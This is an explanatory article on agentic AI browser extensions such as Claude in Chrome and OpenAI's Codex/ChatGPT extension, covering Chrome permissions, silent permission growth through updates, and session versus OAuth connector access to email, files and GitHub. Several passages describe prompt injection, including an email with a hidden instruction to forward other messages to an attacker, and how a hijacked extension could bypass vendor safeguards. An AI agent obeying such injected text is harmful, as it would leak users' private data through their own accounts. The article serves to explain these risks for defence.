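# Agentic AI browser extensions: how they gain access to email, files, code and other sites, and why attackers want to control them

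## What an agentic browser extension is

An agentic browser extension is an add-on that lets an AI model read pages and take actions in a person's own web browser. The model can open tabs, click, type and fill in forms, and it works inside the accounts where that person has already logged in. The best-known ones are Anthropic's Claude in Chrome and OpenAI's, released under the names Codex and ChatGPT. They run in Google Chrome on desktop computers. People install them for chores that span several websites, such as copying figures from a supplier's portal into a spreadsheet. Attackers want to control these extensions because they could then use the accounts that the browser has open.

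### One task from start to finish

Suppose someone asks Claude in Chrome to find last month's electricity invoice in Gmail and save it to Google Drive with the amount in the file name. The extension does this by repeating a short cycle that involves several pieces of software each time.

Zenity Labs' *Claude in Chrome*, an analysis of the beta that Anthropic released in December 2025, describes those pieces. (Zenity sells security for AI agents, which could bias its judgements of risk more than its list of parts.) The user enters the request in a side panel at the edge of the browser window. A background process, a part of the extension with no window of its own, keeps track of the task and coordinates the other parts. The extension reads the Gmail tab with a content script, which is code that it runs inside the web page. It then sends the page's content and the request to Anthropic's servers,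 where the model runs.

The model answers with a tool call, a structured request for one step, such as typing the electricity company's name into Gmail's search box. The extension carries out the step in the tab and sends back a tool result, which might be the page's updated text or a new screenshot. The model uses that result to work out the next step. Filing the invoice could take a dozen rounds: search, open the message, read the amount, press Gmail's button for saving the attachment to Drive, switch to Drive in another tab, rename the file, move it, and check that it is in the right folder.

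The model's input in each round varies. According to Zenity Labs, most agents of this kind work from an accessibility tree, an outline of the page in which every button and text box has its own identifier. Claude can also request the page's plain text, which suits long articles, or a screenshot. Sources differ on which component does the clicking. Zenity Labs attributed it to the content scripts, whereas Anthropic's *Get started with Claude in Chrome* says Chrome's debugging interface lets Claude click, type and take screenshots. Both may be true of different steps or versions.

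The side panel now opens a session of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for longer pieces of work, according to Anthropic's *The Claude in Chrome side panel is now Claude Cowork*. The session belongs to the person's account rather than to one computer, so someone can start the invoice job in the browser and continue the conversation on a phone. The tabs stay in Chrome on the first machine, and Chrome has to remain open there for the work in them to go on.

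A task can also start outside the side panel. Claude's desktop app and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, can both send work to the extension. Tasks for OpenAI's version usually start in the Codex app, which opens Chrome if it isn't already running. The user doesn't have to watch, because Claude works in its own tab group while the user reads something else. Claude can also repeat a task on a daily or weekly schedule. How often it must stop to ask for consent depends on the settings.

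Anything the model reads must first be sent to the vendor. OpenAI's guide, *Codex Chrome extension*, states that the company keeps no separate complete record of what the extension does in Chrome, but does store browser activity that becomes part of the task, including page text and screenshots. If Codex read an electricity bill during a task, for example, OpenAI would store that content.

### What the browser keeps apart, and what the agent joins

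An extension is a small program that adds functions to a browser. Its package contains a manifest, a file that lists the extension's parts and the extension permissions it needs. These permissions are powers that the browser grants, such as reading all sites or controlling tabs. Ordinary web pages don't have these powers, and browsers try to isolate pages from one another.

Browsers separate sites by origin, which is the combination of scheme, host name and port. Gmail and Drive belong to the same company, but the browser treats them as two origins because one host name begins with "mail" and the other with "drive". The same-origin policy stops one site's code from reading another site's data, so a recipe site in one tab cannot read a bank statement open in another.

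In the invoice task, data does cross that line. The model reads the amount in Gmail and types it into a file name in Drive. The browser doesn't block this, because no script from Gmail touched Drive and the extension has permission to work in both tabs. Zenity Labs argues that the policy's designers assumed a human decides what moves between sites, and that an agent which reads one site and acts on another removes this assumption while leaving the policy formally intact. That seems right, and simply forbidding the crossing would stop the agent from doing what the person asked.

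Neither site requires a password, because the browser is already signed in to Google. The browser usually keeps a signed-in session in a cookie, a small piece of data that a site stores in the browser and gets back with each request. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* describes the extension as "using your existing logins". Zenity Labs found no setting in the December beta for using the extension while logged out, and pointed out that a website cannot distinguish the agent's clicks from the user's.

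Software also commonly accesses accounts through OAuth tokens, which are revocable keys that let one service use a person's account on another within stated limits called scopes. A scheduling app might hold a token that only lets it read a calendar. A signed-in session has no scopes, so the agent can attempt anything in Gmail that the person could do by hand, including emptying the mailbox. The exception is when the site requires the password again for a sensitive step.

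Prompt injection is text that someone places in content a model reads to make the model follow it as an instruction. It can work because the user's request and the page's content reach the model through the same channel, and models do not reliably distinguish instructions they should follow from other text. In an example from Anthropic, a user asks Claude to draft replies to emails, and one of the emails contains a hidden instruction to forward the others to an attacker.

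A confused deputy is a program that someone gets to use its authority for them when they lack that authority themselves. The computer scientist Norm Hardy introduced the term in 1988 with the story of a compiler, a program that translates source code, which had permission to write files in a protected directory. A user told it to save some output under the name of the billing file in that directory, and the compiler overwrote the billing records, which the user could not have accessed directly. An extension that obeys a line in a stranger's email is in much the same position as the compiler, because it can open a whole mailbox that the stranger can't.

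### Assistants that read, extensions that act, and AI browsers

Many AI extensions do far less than this. A sidebar that summarises an article or polishes a paragraph only has to read the page and perhaps insert some text. Sider and MaxAI, third-party assistants that offer models from several companies in one sidebar, became known for this kind of help. According to Google's figures in *What's new in web extensions* (Mihajlija, 2026), 17% of the extensions that developers made for Chrome's store over the previous twelve months use AI. That share includes both simple writing aids and full agents, so it gives little indication of how many can act.

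Unlike an assistant that only reads, an agentic browser extension can send an email in its user's name. A read-only assistant can still leak what it has read. A single product sometimes offers both kinds of assistant. *ChatGPT gains control of Chrome tabs to fill forms and send messages* (Rijo, 2026) explains that the current ChatGPT extension has a Chat mode, which gathers information from the open tabs, and a Work mode, which controls the tabs and can send messages, submit forms and download files. In one of OpenAI's sample requests, ChatGPT fills out a form before a visit to a new dentist and then adds the appointment to two calendars.

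An AI browser has the agent built in. Perplexity, an AI search company, makes one called Comet, and OpenAI made one called Atlas. Axios' *OpenAI is launching a web browser called Atlas* (2025) reports that Atlas runs on Chromium, the open-source engine that also powers Chrome. A person who switches to an AI browser has to log in to everything again, or at least import their old data, while an extension runs in the browser where they are already logged in.

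Zenity Labs barely distinguishes agentic extensions from AI browsers, and calls Claude in Chrome "less a browser extension than a new kind of browser altogether". The comparison is fair when it comes to the user's accounts, since in both cases a model reads untrusted pages and acts with the user's logins. It is less accurate as a description of the software, because an extension gets its powers through Chrome's permission system, while the maker of an AI browser can build the agent into the program itself and give it powers that no extension could obtain. A flaw in an AI browser is therefore evidence about extensions only where both share the mechanism, as they do when an attacker hides instructions in a page's text, but not when a browser mishandles its own address bar.

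Desktop assistants now also come with small browsers of their own. OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* says that the app's browser keeps its own state, separate from the user's Chrome profile. OpenAI recommends this browser for public pages and for testing websites under development. It recommends the extension for anything that needs the existing profile, the signed-in session or the open tabs. Its Codex guide names Gmail, LinkedIn, Salesforce and internal company tools as typical destinations for the extension, so tasks that involve valuable accounts go there.

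### From a thousand testers to millions of installations

Anthropic opened a research preview of Claude in Chrome to 1,000 subscribers to its Max plan on 26 August 2025, according to its *Claude in Chrome Release Notes* (2025). It raised that number to 10,000 on 16 September and admitted the rest of the Max waiting list on 29 September. It then opened the extension to all Max subscribers on 24 November and to every paid plan on 18 December, still as a beta.

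The September updates let Claude work across several tabs at once and gave it built-in knowledge of how to navigate Gmail, Google Docs, Google Calendar, Slack and GitHub, the site where many programmers keep their code. Anthropic added scheduled tasks in November and the connections to Claude Code and the desktop app in December. In 2026 it dropped the beta label and declared the extension generally available on all paid plans.

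OpenAI released a whole browser, Atlas, on 21 October 2025, before releasing its Codex extension on 7 May 2026. According to MacRumors' *OpenAI's Codex Now Works in Chrome With New Extension* (2026), OpenAI had already let the desktop Codex app operate other programs and noticed that most of the common workflows took place in the browser, so it built the extension to handle browser work that plugins and programming interfaces could not. Codex had more than 4 million weekly users by then.

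The ChatGPT extension still did little in the summer. TechRadar's *I gave ChatGPT access to my mess of open Chrome tabs* tested the side chat OpenAI announced on 30 July, which could answer questions about a YouTube video, the open tabs or a highlighted passage. The extension gained control over the tabs on 15 October 2026. Gangwar (2026), in *ChatGPT can now do more in Google Chrome*, adds that it can fill in forms with information from the user's ChatGPT history and connected plugins, so it can draw on more than what the browser shows. OpenAI announced the update for all ChatGPT plans, though Rijo found it unclear whether every plan includes tab control.

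OpenAI's two extensions appear to be the same product, renamed. Slashdot's *ChatGPT Can Peek At Your Chrome Tabs Now* (2026) links to a store address for the ChatGPT extension, which contains the same identifier that OpenAI's *Codex Chrome extension* guide gives for the Codex extension. If so, the programming tool that people installed in May had become a general-purpose assistant by October.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas retirement* confirms that the company has retired its Atlas browser. OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* set 9 August 2026 as the last day, about a month after the planned announcement. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills its Atlas browser after just eight months* reported that Atlas's features were moving into an updated Chrome extension, but OpenAI's notice also points people who want the deeper agentic work to the ChatGPT desktop app. It directs people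 who want help inside Chrome to the extension or sidebar. Engadget's *OpenAI's browser isn't dead, it just moved to the ChatGPT app* accordingly describes the change as a relocation rather than a retreat. For people who want OpenAI's agent next to their everyday tabs, the Chrome extension replaces Atlas.

The Chrome Web Store's *Anthropic* page showed 500,000 users of Claude's extension in January 2026. The store's *Claude* listing showed 5 million when the newest version was dated 13 April, and the store showed 12 million alongside the version of 28 July. The latest figure, 21 million alongside a version dated 4 November, comes from a third-party copy of the store's data in Extension Auditor's *Claude Chrome extension security report*. If that figure is accurate, the count rose 42-fold in about ten months. These figures count browsers with the extension installed and do not show how many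 people let it act in a given week. That number is probably much lower, since Claude in Chrome requires a paid plan.

The public record of user numbers is shorter for OpenAI's extension. The Chrome Web Store's *Codex* listing showed 80,000 users alongside the launch version of 7 May 2026. The *Codex* page on ExtScope, an independent tracker, showed 1 million on 5 June, after a gain of 200,000 in a week. Both counts predate the October update that brought tab control to ChatGPT's much larger user base.

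## The browser permissions granted at installation

When someone clicks "Add to Chrome" on an agentic extension, the browser lists what the extension will be able to do. The person must accept the whole list to install it. Anthropic names fifteen permissions that Claude in Chrome requires and gives a reason for each. OpenAI instead reproduces the warnings that Chrome may show for the Codex extension, so its list would omit any permission that produces no warning.

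### What each permission allows

An extension's manifest lists named permissions, such as the one for downloads, separately from host permissions, which specify the sites where the extension may work. According to Google, host permissions let an extension insert content scripts into matching pages, send requests to those sites and read the addresses and titles of their tabs. An extension can request host permissions for every site at once.

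The debugger permission is the most powerful one that either vendor lists. It gives an extension access to Chrome's remote debugging protocol, a set of commands that programmers normally use to find faults in their own pages. The extension can attach to a tab, follow its network traffic and change the page's content, according to Google's *chrome.debugger*. It can also send mouse and keyboard input, although Google withholds some other parts of the protocol for security reasons. The debugger works without host permissions, so Google's *Permissions*, a reference list of every permission and its warning, gives it a warning about data on all websites.

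| Permission | What Chrome allows | Vendor's stated purpose | Warning at installation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debugger | Inspecting and changing open pages, following their network traffic, sending clicks and keystrokes | Claude: clicking, typing and taking screenshots | "Access the page debugger backend" and "Read and change all your data on all websites" |
| Host access to all sites | Running content scripts in any page and sending requests to any site | Codex: operating the browser during a task | "Read and change all your data on all websites" |
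| Scripting | Inserting code into pages where the extension has host access | Claude: reading the text of web pages | None |
| Tabs | Seeing the address and title of every tab | Claude: opening, closing and switching tabs | "Read your browsing history" |
| Alarms | Running the extension's code at set times | Claude: scheduled tasks | None |
| Downloads | Starting and managing downloads | Claude: saving files from websites and opening them | "Manage your downloads" |
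| History | Reading and changing the record of visited pages | Codex: finding entries that are relevant to a task | "Read and change your browsing history on all signed-in devices" |
| Native messaging | Exchanging messages with desktop programs that are set up for it | Claude: working with Claude's desktop app and Claude Code | "Communicate with cooperating native applications" |

Codex's warnings also cover the debugger, downloads and native applications, but OpenAI gives only one general reason for all the permissions, which is that they let the extension operate the browser.

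Chrome shows no warning for eight of the fifteen permissions on Anthropic's list. Most of these eight are minor, such as those for opening a side panel and playing notification sounds. Scripting is more serious because it lets the extension put code into web pages, but it depends on host access, which has its own warning. Host access isn't on the list, presumably because the manifest declares it separately. Claude in Chrome must have some host access, since the listed permission for changing network requests does nothing without it.

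Anthropic's reasons describe how it uses each permission, which is often more narrowly than Chrome allows. For example, it uses the permission for changing network requests to identify the extension to Anthropic's servers, and the permission for seeing which pages the browser visits to intervene on high-risk sites. The reason for the tabs permission is a poor match for what the permission does, because Google's list says that extensions can usually work with tabs without it. The permission mainly adds access to the tabs' addresses and titles. Google explains the resulting warning, which must puzzle many people, by saying that an extension may only want to open a new tab, but the same interface can reveal the address of every tab that opens.

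None of the warnings mentions an AI model, and an ad blocker or grammar checker with the same permissions would produce the same warnings. They tell users that the software can read and change data on all websites, but not that a model on the vendor's servers will choose the clicks, or that text on a page could influence its choices. The all-sites warning was also common before these agents existed, so people who had installed a few extensions had probably accepted it before. *Towards Browser Controls to Protect Cookies from Malicious Extensions* (2024), an academic study, found that 35.3% of the 122,951 extensions in Chrome's store in March 2024 requested broad host access, meaning access to every page or to all pages that use one of the web's two basic protocols.

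### What Chrome enforces and what the vendor's code holds back

Chrome never grants an extension a permission that its manifest doesn't request, according to Chromium's *Extension Permissions*, which describes how the browser's code handles permissions. Claude's fifteen permissions don't include history or bookmarks, so Chrome would block the extension from using either interface, regardless of the model's output. The Codex extension has warnings for both history and bookmarks.

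Within these limits, Chrome doesn't check individual actions. The debugger permission covers a click on "Pay now" as well as a click on "Next page", because the browser handles both as clicks at a position in a tab.

The vendor's own software adds finer controls. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes approval settings, permissions for individual sites and a list of prohibited actions that includes purchases. Users manage the site permissions on a settings page inside the extension. OpenAI explains that Chrome's permissions make browser work possible, and that Codex then applies its own confirmations, allowlists and blocklists.

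Chrome grants the Codex extension access to browsing history once, at installation. Codex then asks the user each time before using the history, and OpenAI offers no option to always allow it. This is stricter than Chrome requires. But if a fault in OpenAI's software skipped the question, Chrome would still supply the history, because the extension already has permission.

Anthropic's software can also skip its own site check by design. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) describes an auto mode in which a classifier automatically checks the agent's actions for safety. When the classifier approves a browser action on a site, the extension skips its own check for that site, unless the user's Claude Code rules deny the extension access to at least one site. The handbook therefore advises people who want to block a site in every mode to write a deny rule rather than rely on the extension's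 settings alone. Anthropic may have good reasons for this design, since two checks on the same action would often be redundant. The extension can skip the site check only because that check is part of Anthropic's code, whereas Chrome's permissions are the same in every mode.

Because of how these extensions are built, the browser can't be relied on to stop an attacker if the extension's own safeguards fail. In *Site Isolation is Dead*, a paper for the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, Lee, Keum and colleagues examined seven agentic extensions, including Sider. In all seven, a background process carries out the agent's work and has full access to the extension's interfaces with the browser. The content scripts, which run close to untrusted pages, can typically use only messaging and storage. Lee and colleagues didn't examine Claude in Chrome or Codex, but Claude has the same main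 parts. Chrome trusts the background process and doesn't verify that the user approved its commands. An attacker who controlled that process could ignore the vendor's settings and would be limited only by the manifest.

The vendor's layer is still useful because it can stop ordinary mistakes by the model and, unlike Chrome's permissions, can distinguish a payment from a click to the next page. But it only works while the vendor's code is correct and under the vendor's control.

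Chrome lets users withhold host access from an extension on some sites. According to Chromium's documentation, the extension then doesn't have that access, so the browser itself enforces the limit. This may do little against an agent that holds the debugger permission, because the debugger doesn't need host access. Chrome also requires separate consent, on the extension's details page, before an extension can work with local file addresses or in incognito windows. Companies can impose further limits through browser policies.

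### How an extension's powers grow after installation

Chrome checks for new versions of extensions at startup and every few hours, and installs them automatically by default, according to Google's *The Chrome Extension update lifecycle*. It waits until the extension is idle. An open side panel counts as activity, so someone who keeps the agent open all day may only get the new version after restarting the browser. Claude's extension is updated often. The Chrome Web Store offered version 1.0.75 on 3 June 2026 and version 1.0.84 on 28 July.

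If an extension update requests a permission that brings a new warning, Chrome disables the extension and asks the user to accept the change, according to Google's *Permission warning guidelines*. Chromium's documentation says a new permission doesn't disable the extension if it has no warning, or if something broader that the user has granted already covers its warning. Chrome's Oliver Dunk likewise told a developer in a forum thread, Lobanov's *Extension new permissions* (2025), that Chrome shows no prompt if the user has already consented to something "wider in scope".

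The cookies permission has no warning on Google's list, and it applies to whatever sites the extension has host access to. Under this rule, the developer of an extension that already has host access to all sites could add the permission in an update and gain access to every site's cookies, including those that keep people signed in, without any prompt from Chrome. Adding the bookmarks permission would normally trigger a prompt because it has its own warning. Anthropic's list doesn't include the cookies permission.

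Chrome also keeps a record of past consent. If an extension drops a permission in one update and requests it again in a later one, Chrome won't disable the extension for users who had already granted it. An extension requests optional permissions while it is running, so adding one to the manifest never disables the extension. Instead, Chrome prompts the user when the extension first tries to obtain the permission.

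Many new features need no new permission because the extension already has the ones they require. For example, Anthropic explains on a help page that the native messaging permission will connect the extension to Claude's desktop app and Claude Code "once we enable that capability". The wording is out of date, since the same page describes both connections as working, but it indicates that Anthropic requested the permission before the feature was ready. People who installed the extension in the meantime had already accepted the warning about native applications, so Chrome had no reason to ask them again when Anthropic turned the connections on.

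Something similar probably happened with OpenAI's extension. If it is the renamed Codex extension, its existing permissions for the debugger and all websites would have been enough for the October 2026 tab-control update (Rijo and Moon, 2026, *ChatGPT can now look at your Chrome tabs to do tasks*). Earlier users could then have received the new abilities without a browser prompt. The store listing for the 2 December 2026 version, OpenAI's *ChatGPT*, showed 11 million users.

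Developers have a strong incentive to ask for broad permissions at the start. Maddock's *I lost 50,000 Chrome extension users after adding required permissions* describes an update that needed one more permission, for changing sites' access to features such as the camera and microphone. Chrome disabled the extension and asked users to approve the change. The extension lost 50,000 users in a few days, compared with about 700 uninstalls on an average day. Competition can also lead developers to request broad permissions. An AI extension's developer said in a GitHub discussion, *Permission now requires "read and change all your data on all websites"?*, that the team had looked at rivals such as Monica and Sider and then requested similarly broad access. One user replied that this might worry people. Google recommends optional permissions wherever possible, but those would mean more interruptions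 for an agent that moves between sites.

There is a reasonable case for Chrome's rule. Chromium's developers want to show as few warnings as they can while keeping them accurate, and a prompt about one site would add nothing for someone who has already allowed access to all sites. The rule works well for extensions that keep doing roughly the same job, but less well for agents, which can go from answering questions about a page to sending messages with the same permissions.

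The model behind an agentic extension can change without any update to the extension. Chrome's current extension rules, Manifest V3, require developers to put all executable code in the package, where the store can review it, instead of fetching JavaScript from a server. Seetharam, Nabeel and Melicher (2025) explain in *Malicious GenAI Chrome Extensions* that this is meant to make extensions safer. An agentic extension can comply fully and still receive each step from a server, because the model runs there. If the vendor replaces the model or changes its instructions, the agent may behave differently even though the package Google reviewed is the same.

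Dishonest developers can also publish a harmless extension and add harmful code in a later update. Seetharam and colleagues at the security company Palo Alto Networks describe this technique, among others, in a study of 5,551 extensions with AI-related names or descriptions, all released between January and mid-September 2025. They identified 154 malicious ones, about 2.8%, that nobody had reported before. Harmful code can also be added after an extension changes hands, as happened to The Great Suspender, a popular extension, after its developer sold it. In both cases, the new code has every permission that users gave the old version.

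### How AI extensions compare with others

LayerX's *Enterprise Browser Extension Security Report 2026* (2026) is the broadest recent comparison of AI extensions with other browser extensions. It draws on more than a million devices in companies that use LayerX's software to monitor and block extensions. LayerX sells this software, so it benefits when companies consider extensions dangerous. It now belongs to Akamai, a larger company that also sells security services, according to a notice above Gomez's *Shadow AI, Rogue Agents, and Data Leaks* (2026).

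| Share of extensions | AI extensions | All extensions |
|---|---|---|
| Request access to cookies | 18.2% | 6.7% |
| Request scripting | 41.9% | 15.4% |
| Request access to tabs | 39.4% | 19.9% |
| Have a known vulnerability | 16.3% | 10.8% |
| Changed permissions in the past 12 months | 25.0% | 4.3% |
| Have "critical" permissions, in LayerX's rating | 16% | 34% |

These percentages are shares of extensions, not of devices or people, and LayerX doesn't say how many extensions were in either group. If the AI group was small, a few products could change its percentages considerably. The second group includes the AI extensions, so the gap between AI and non-AI extensions would be somewhat larger than the table shows.

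The results are less one-sided than LayerX's summary, which calls AI extensions disproportionately risky. AI extensions are less than half as likely as extensions in general to fall into LayerX's "critical" category. LayerX rates about 73% of AI extensions as either "high" or "critical", compared with about 75% of all extensions. Gomez reports for Akamai that nearly 75% of AI extensions request high or critical permissions, but doesn't mention, at least in the article's key takeaways, that other extensions do so about as often. LayerX also says that AI extensions are 60% more likely to have a known vulnerability, although its percentages give 51%.

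The gap in permission changes is the largest, and it matters most for what happens after installation. Part of it may reflect age. An extension that nobody updates can't change its permissions, and LayerX found that 40% of all extensions had gone more than a year without an update, compared with 22% of AI extensions. The figure for permission changes covers changes of any kind, so it doesn't show how many extensions gained powers or how many of the changes made Chrome ask for consent. In LayerX's report, 4.3% of all extensions had changed permissions, and 34% of users had at least one such extension. LayerX's web page for the report seems to confuse the two, giving 34% as the share of all extensions that increased their permissions in a year.

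Independent research covers only parts of this. The 2024 study of the extension stores found that 54.8% of extensions with the cookies permission could read all cookies in the browser, while host permissions restricted the others to cookies from certain sites. LayerX's 18.2% therefore probably includes many AI extensions that can read only some cookies. *Big Help or Big Brother?* (2025) audited tracking and profiling by ten of the most popular AI search assistants for Chrome, but did not compare their permissions with those of other extensions.

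LayerX's AI category also groups writing aids and summarisers with agents. Cookie access is a poor measure of what an agent can reach. Claude in Chrome, for example, doesn't list the cookies permission, so LayerX would probably count it as an extension without cookie access, but it can still use every signed-in session in the browser.

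## How email, files and code come within reach

An AI agent can get into someone's Gmail in two ways. The extension can open Gmail in a tab using the browser's signed-in session, or the assistant can use a connector, which reaches the account with an OAuth token without opening the site. People who use Claude or ChatGPT can easily end up with both kinds of access to the same account, and turning one off leaves the other on.

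### The session route

Suppose someone asks the extension to find a signed contract in Gmail. The extension opens Gmail in a tab, and because the user is already signed in, Google returns the inbox. Google shows no consent screen, since this looks like an ordinary visit by the account's owner. The extension then searches the inbox and opens messages.

Unless the vendor's software stops it, the agent could create a filter in Gmail or permanently delete a message, as the user could. In Drive, it could open a file that a colleague shared years ago or share a file with someone new.

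The extension works only in the Chrome profile where the user installed it. If someone keeps work and personal accounts in separate profiles, the extension in one profile can't reach the accounts in the other.

Each site decides how long its sessions last, and users can end them sooner by signing out. GitHub's *Viewing and managing your sessions* describes a settings page where users can see their active web sessions and revoke each one. Because the agent shares the user's session, revoking it logs both of them out, and the extension regains access once the user logs in again.

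### The connector route

Users set up a connector in the assistant's settings. If they choose Gmail, Claude or ChatGPT sends them to Google, which asks them to sign in and lists the permissions the assistant is requesting. If they approve, Google issues the vendor an OAuth token. When a user later asks for something that requires email, the vendor's servers call Gmail's API with the token. Google checks that the token's permissions cover the request and returns the messages as data rather than as a web page.

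The user doesn't need an open tab for this, or even a computer that is switched on. OpenAI's *Google app for ChatGPT data controls FAQ* describes tasks that start when a new message arrives in a connected Gmail account, with optional conditions on the sender or subject. (OpenAI calls its connectors "apps" and often packages them in plugins.)

Google defines more than a dozen Gmail scopes. These five show the range:

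| Gmail scope | What it allows |
|---|---|
| gmail.readonly | Viewing messages and settings |
| gmail.send | Sending email for the user |
| gmail.modify | Reading, composing and sending email, but not permanent deletion that bypasses the trash |
| gmail.settings.basic | Viewing and changing settings and filters |
| mail.google.com | Reading, composing, sending and permanently deleting all email |

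ChatGPT requests gmail.modify, according to OpenAI's *在 ChatGPT 中使用 Google 應用程式*, a Chinese version of the same FAQ. Unlike a signed-in session, that scope doesn't let ChatGPT manage filters or permanently delete mail immediately. The difference is modest, since the token still lets ChatGPT read the whole mailbox and send from it. Google's scopes mostly limit kinds of action, and none restricts an assistant to one sender or folder. For Drive, ChatGPT's list includes read-only scopes and one for creating, sharing, moving and deleting files.

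Users can't approve only some of the permissions on this list. If they leave a box unticked on Google's screen, ChatGPT asks them to try again and select everything, according to OpenAI's *Connecting and managing app accounts in ChatGPT*. They can connect fewer Google services, but they must approve every permission for the ones they choose, so a person who only wants to search old mail must also let ChatGPT send email. Google's screen for Claude also mentions sending email, according to Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors*.

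The vendor's own settings add a narrower limit. Under ChatGPT's "Allow read actions" setting, ChatGPT can read from a connected account without asking but must ask before it changes anything. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* says that changing such a setting doesn't revoke access already granted at the provider. The token can still be used to send email, and only OpenAI's software enforces the limit. Similarly, Chrome's permissions determine what an extension can access, and the extension's own settings limit how it uses that access.

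Google classes gmail.modify as a restricted scope, so a developer must go through verification to use it, plus a security assessment if the data passes through the developer's servers. An extension that reads a Gmail mailbox in a tab doesn't request a Gmail scope, so these requirements don't cover it.

### One GitHub account, reached both ways

The contrast between the routes is clearest on GitHub because its connectors can be much narrower than Gmail's. A programmer might be able to open forty repositories there, each holding the code and history of one project. Most of them are private and belong to an employer, and the programmer might connect Claude to only two of the forty.

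During setup, GitHub lets the programmer grant access to all repositories or only to specific ones. According to Anthropic, Claude's connector reads file names and contents, but not the history of changes, pull requests (proposed changes) or issues (bug reports and discussions). ChatGPT's connector also reads only the repositories the user selects. OpenAI's *Connecting GitHub to ChatGPT* refers people to Codex if they want to edit and upload code.

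| | Signed-in session in Chrome | Claude's GitHub connector |
|---|---|---|
| Repositories | All forty | The chosen two |
| Actions | Whatever the programmer may do, with a new login check for some changes | Reading file names and contents |
| Lifetime | Until the programmer signs out or GitHub ends the session | Until someone removes the access, if the app can keep renewing its token |
| What GitHub sees | The programmer's browser | An app acting for the programmer |
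| How to end it | Sign out, revoke the web session or remove the extension | Disconnect it in Claude, or revoke or uninstall the app on GitHub |

GitHub enforces the restriction to two repositories, so a mistake by Claude can't widen it. GitHub can do this because Anthropic built the connector as a GitHub App, the newer of two kinds of integration. With the older kind, an OAuth app, a developer who only needs to read code must, according to GitHub, request a scope that also allows editing the code and the repository's settings. An OAuth app can also reach every repository that the user can. How narrow a connector's access is therefore depends on which controls the service offers and whether the vendor uses them.

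Companies can add further checks to a connector. If a company requires single sign-on, each user must authorise Claude separately for that company, and GitHub hides the company's private repositories from the connector until they do, according to Anthropic's *Use the GitHub integration*. The extension doesn't face this check. If a user is already signed in and can see a private repository in a tab, the agent can see it too.

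Some organisations accept connections to GitHub only from approved internet addresses. OpenAI tells them to add its servers' addresses to their approved list so that ChatGPT's connector can reach GitHub. An extension in an employee's browser at the office doesn't need this exception, because its requests already come from an approved address.

A token that lets a GitHub App act independently of a user expires after an hour, according to GitHub. A token that lets the app act for a user lasts eight hours by default and comes with a refresh token, which the app can exchange for a new pair of tokens within six months. Developers can also opt out of expiry for user tokens, according to GitHub's *Refreshing user access tokens*. Because each exchange replaces the refresh token too, an app in regular use could keep its access for years without asking the user again. Short lifetimes reduce the damage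 from a leaked token, but they don't end a connection that the user has forgotten about.

**Logging.** When a GitHub App acts for a user, GitHub indicates that the app did it. Organisations can also trace activity to a particular token. GitHub's *Authentication Metadata for Git Events* (2023) announced this feature as a public beta for code transfers. When an agent uses the programmer's browser session instead, its edits look like the programmer's own. An investigator would need the vendor's records, which are incomplete for OpenAI's extension. OpenAI's records for connectors can be fuller. *Data sharing and privacy for apps in ChatGPT* says that administrators of eligible Enterprise and Edu workspaces may be able to see the requests sent to an app, related response information, and when people connected or disconnected accounts.

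To answer a question about code, ChatGPT turns the user's prompt into search queries and sends them to GitHub. OpenAI says that a connected service may also receive relevant parts of the conversation, relevant memories from earlier chats, and the user's approximate location. If the agent uses the site in a browser tab instead, the site receives the usual information about the browser and whatever the agent types. Neither route is clearly more private, although people may not expect a connector to share parts of their conversation.

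GitHub limits what can be done through a signed-in browser session alone. *Sudo mode* describes how the site asks signed-in users to authenticate again before certain high-impact actions. These include authorising a third-party application, creating a personal access token and adding an SSH key, which lets another machine access the account's code. All three would give access that outlasts the browser session. GitHub's examples don't include ordinary edits to code.

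Once the user has authenticated, the session stays in sudo mode for two hours, and each further sensitive action restarts the two-hour period. The agent shares that session, so during that time it can presumably also perform sensitive actions without the user authenticating again.

On GitHub, installing an app gives it access to an account's chosen repositories, while authorising it is a separate step that lets it act for a particular person. According to GitHub, only that person can revoke the authorisation, but an organisation's owners can uninstall the app from the organisation's account. The app stays installed after the employee who installed it leaves. Revoking an authorisation also revokes its tokens, according to GitHub's *Token expiration and revocation*.

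### Where the routes merge

The two-repository limit applies only to the connector. If the programmer has also installed Claude in Chrome, the agent can open any of the other thirty-eight repositories in a tab, unless a setting in the extension blocks GitHub. Someone who chose the two repositories carefully may believe that Claude can't see the rest.

Anthropic's side panel now combines the two routes. Anthropic says the panel runs as a Cowork session, so the user's connectors, skills (saved instructions for particular kinds of task) and plugins (which add further tools) work there as they do in the desktop app. In response to one request, the agent could search a mailbox through the Gmail connector and then type the result into a form in a tab. The connectors also remain available if the user continues on a phone. On Enterprise plans, the panel keeps its older form until the company enables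 the new one.

Claude's live editing of Google Docs uses both routes at once. Claude changes the document through a connector, while a pane beside the chat displays it through the Google session in the user's browser. If the connector and the browser session use different Google accounts, Claude points this out and offers to switch.

According to OpenAI, Codex can also choose between routes, using a plugin when a dedicated integration is available and Chrome when it needs a logged-in site. Gangwar gives an example from the October 2026 version of the ChatGPT extension, which can pull receipts from Gmail and submit them on a company's internal reimbursement page. Gmail has a connector, but the reimbursement page often won't, so the agent has to submit the receipts through the browser.

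The extension can also access chat history, which is another source of private information. If ChatGPT summarised a contract from Drive in March, the summary may still be in the history in October, even if the user has since disconnected Drive. OpenAI says that disconnecting an account doesn't automatically delete existing conversations or saved memories.

OpenAI has also built a version of the session route that keeps a session's broad access but, like a connector, doesn't need the user's browser. MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature* describes a browser on OpenAI's computers in which the user signs in to a site once. OpenAI doesn't store the password there, but it saves the cookies, so ChatGPT can return to the account later while the user's computer is off. MacStories' reviewer signed in to two sites on an iPhone and could use the same sessions from a Mac.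 Removing the Chrome extension wouldn't delete those cookies, because they are in the cloud browser, which has its own setting for deleting them.

### Signing in without seeing the password

Agents that use the browser's existing sessions once couldn't access accounts the user wasn't signed in to. Password managers can now sign the agent in. 1Password's integration with Claude, for example, is in beta for Mac users on paid Claude plans.

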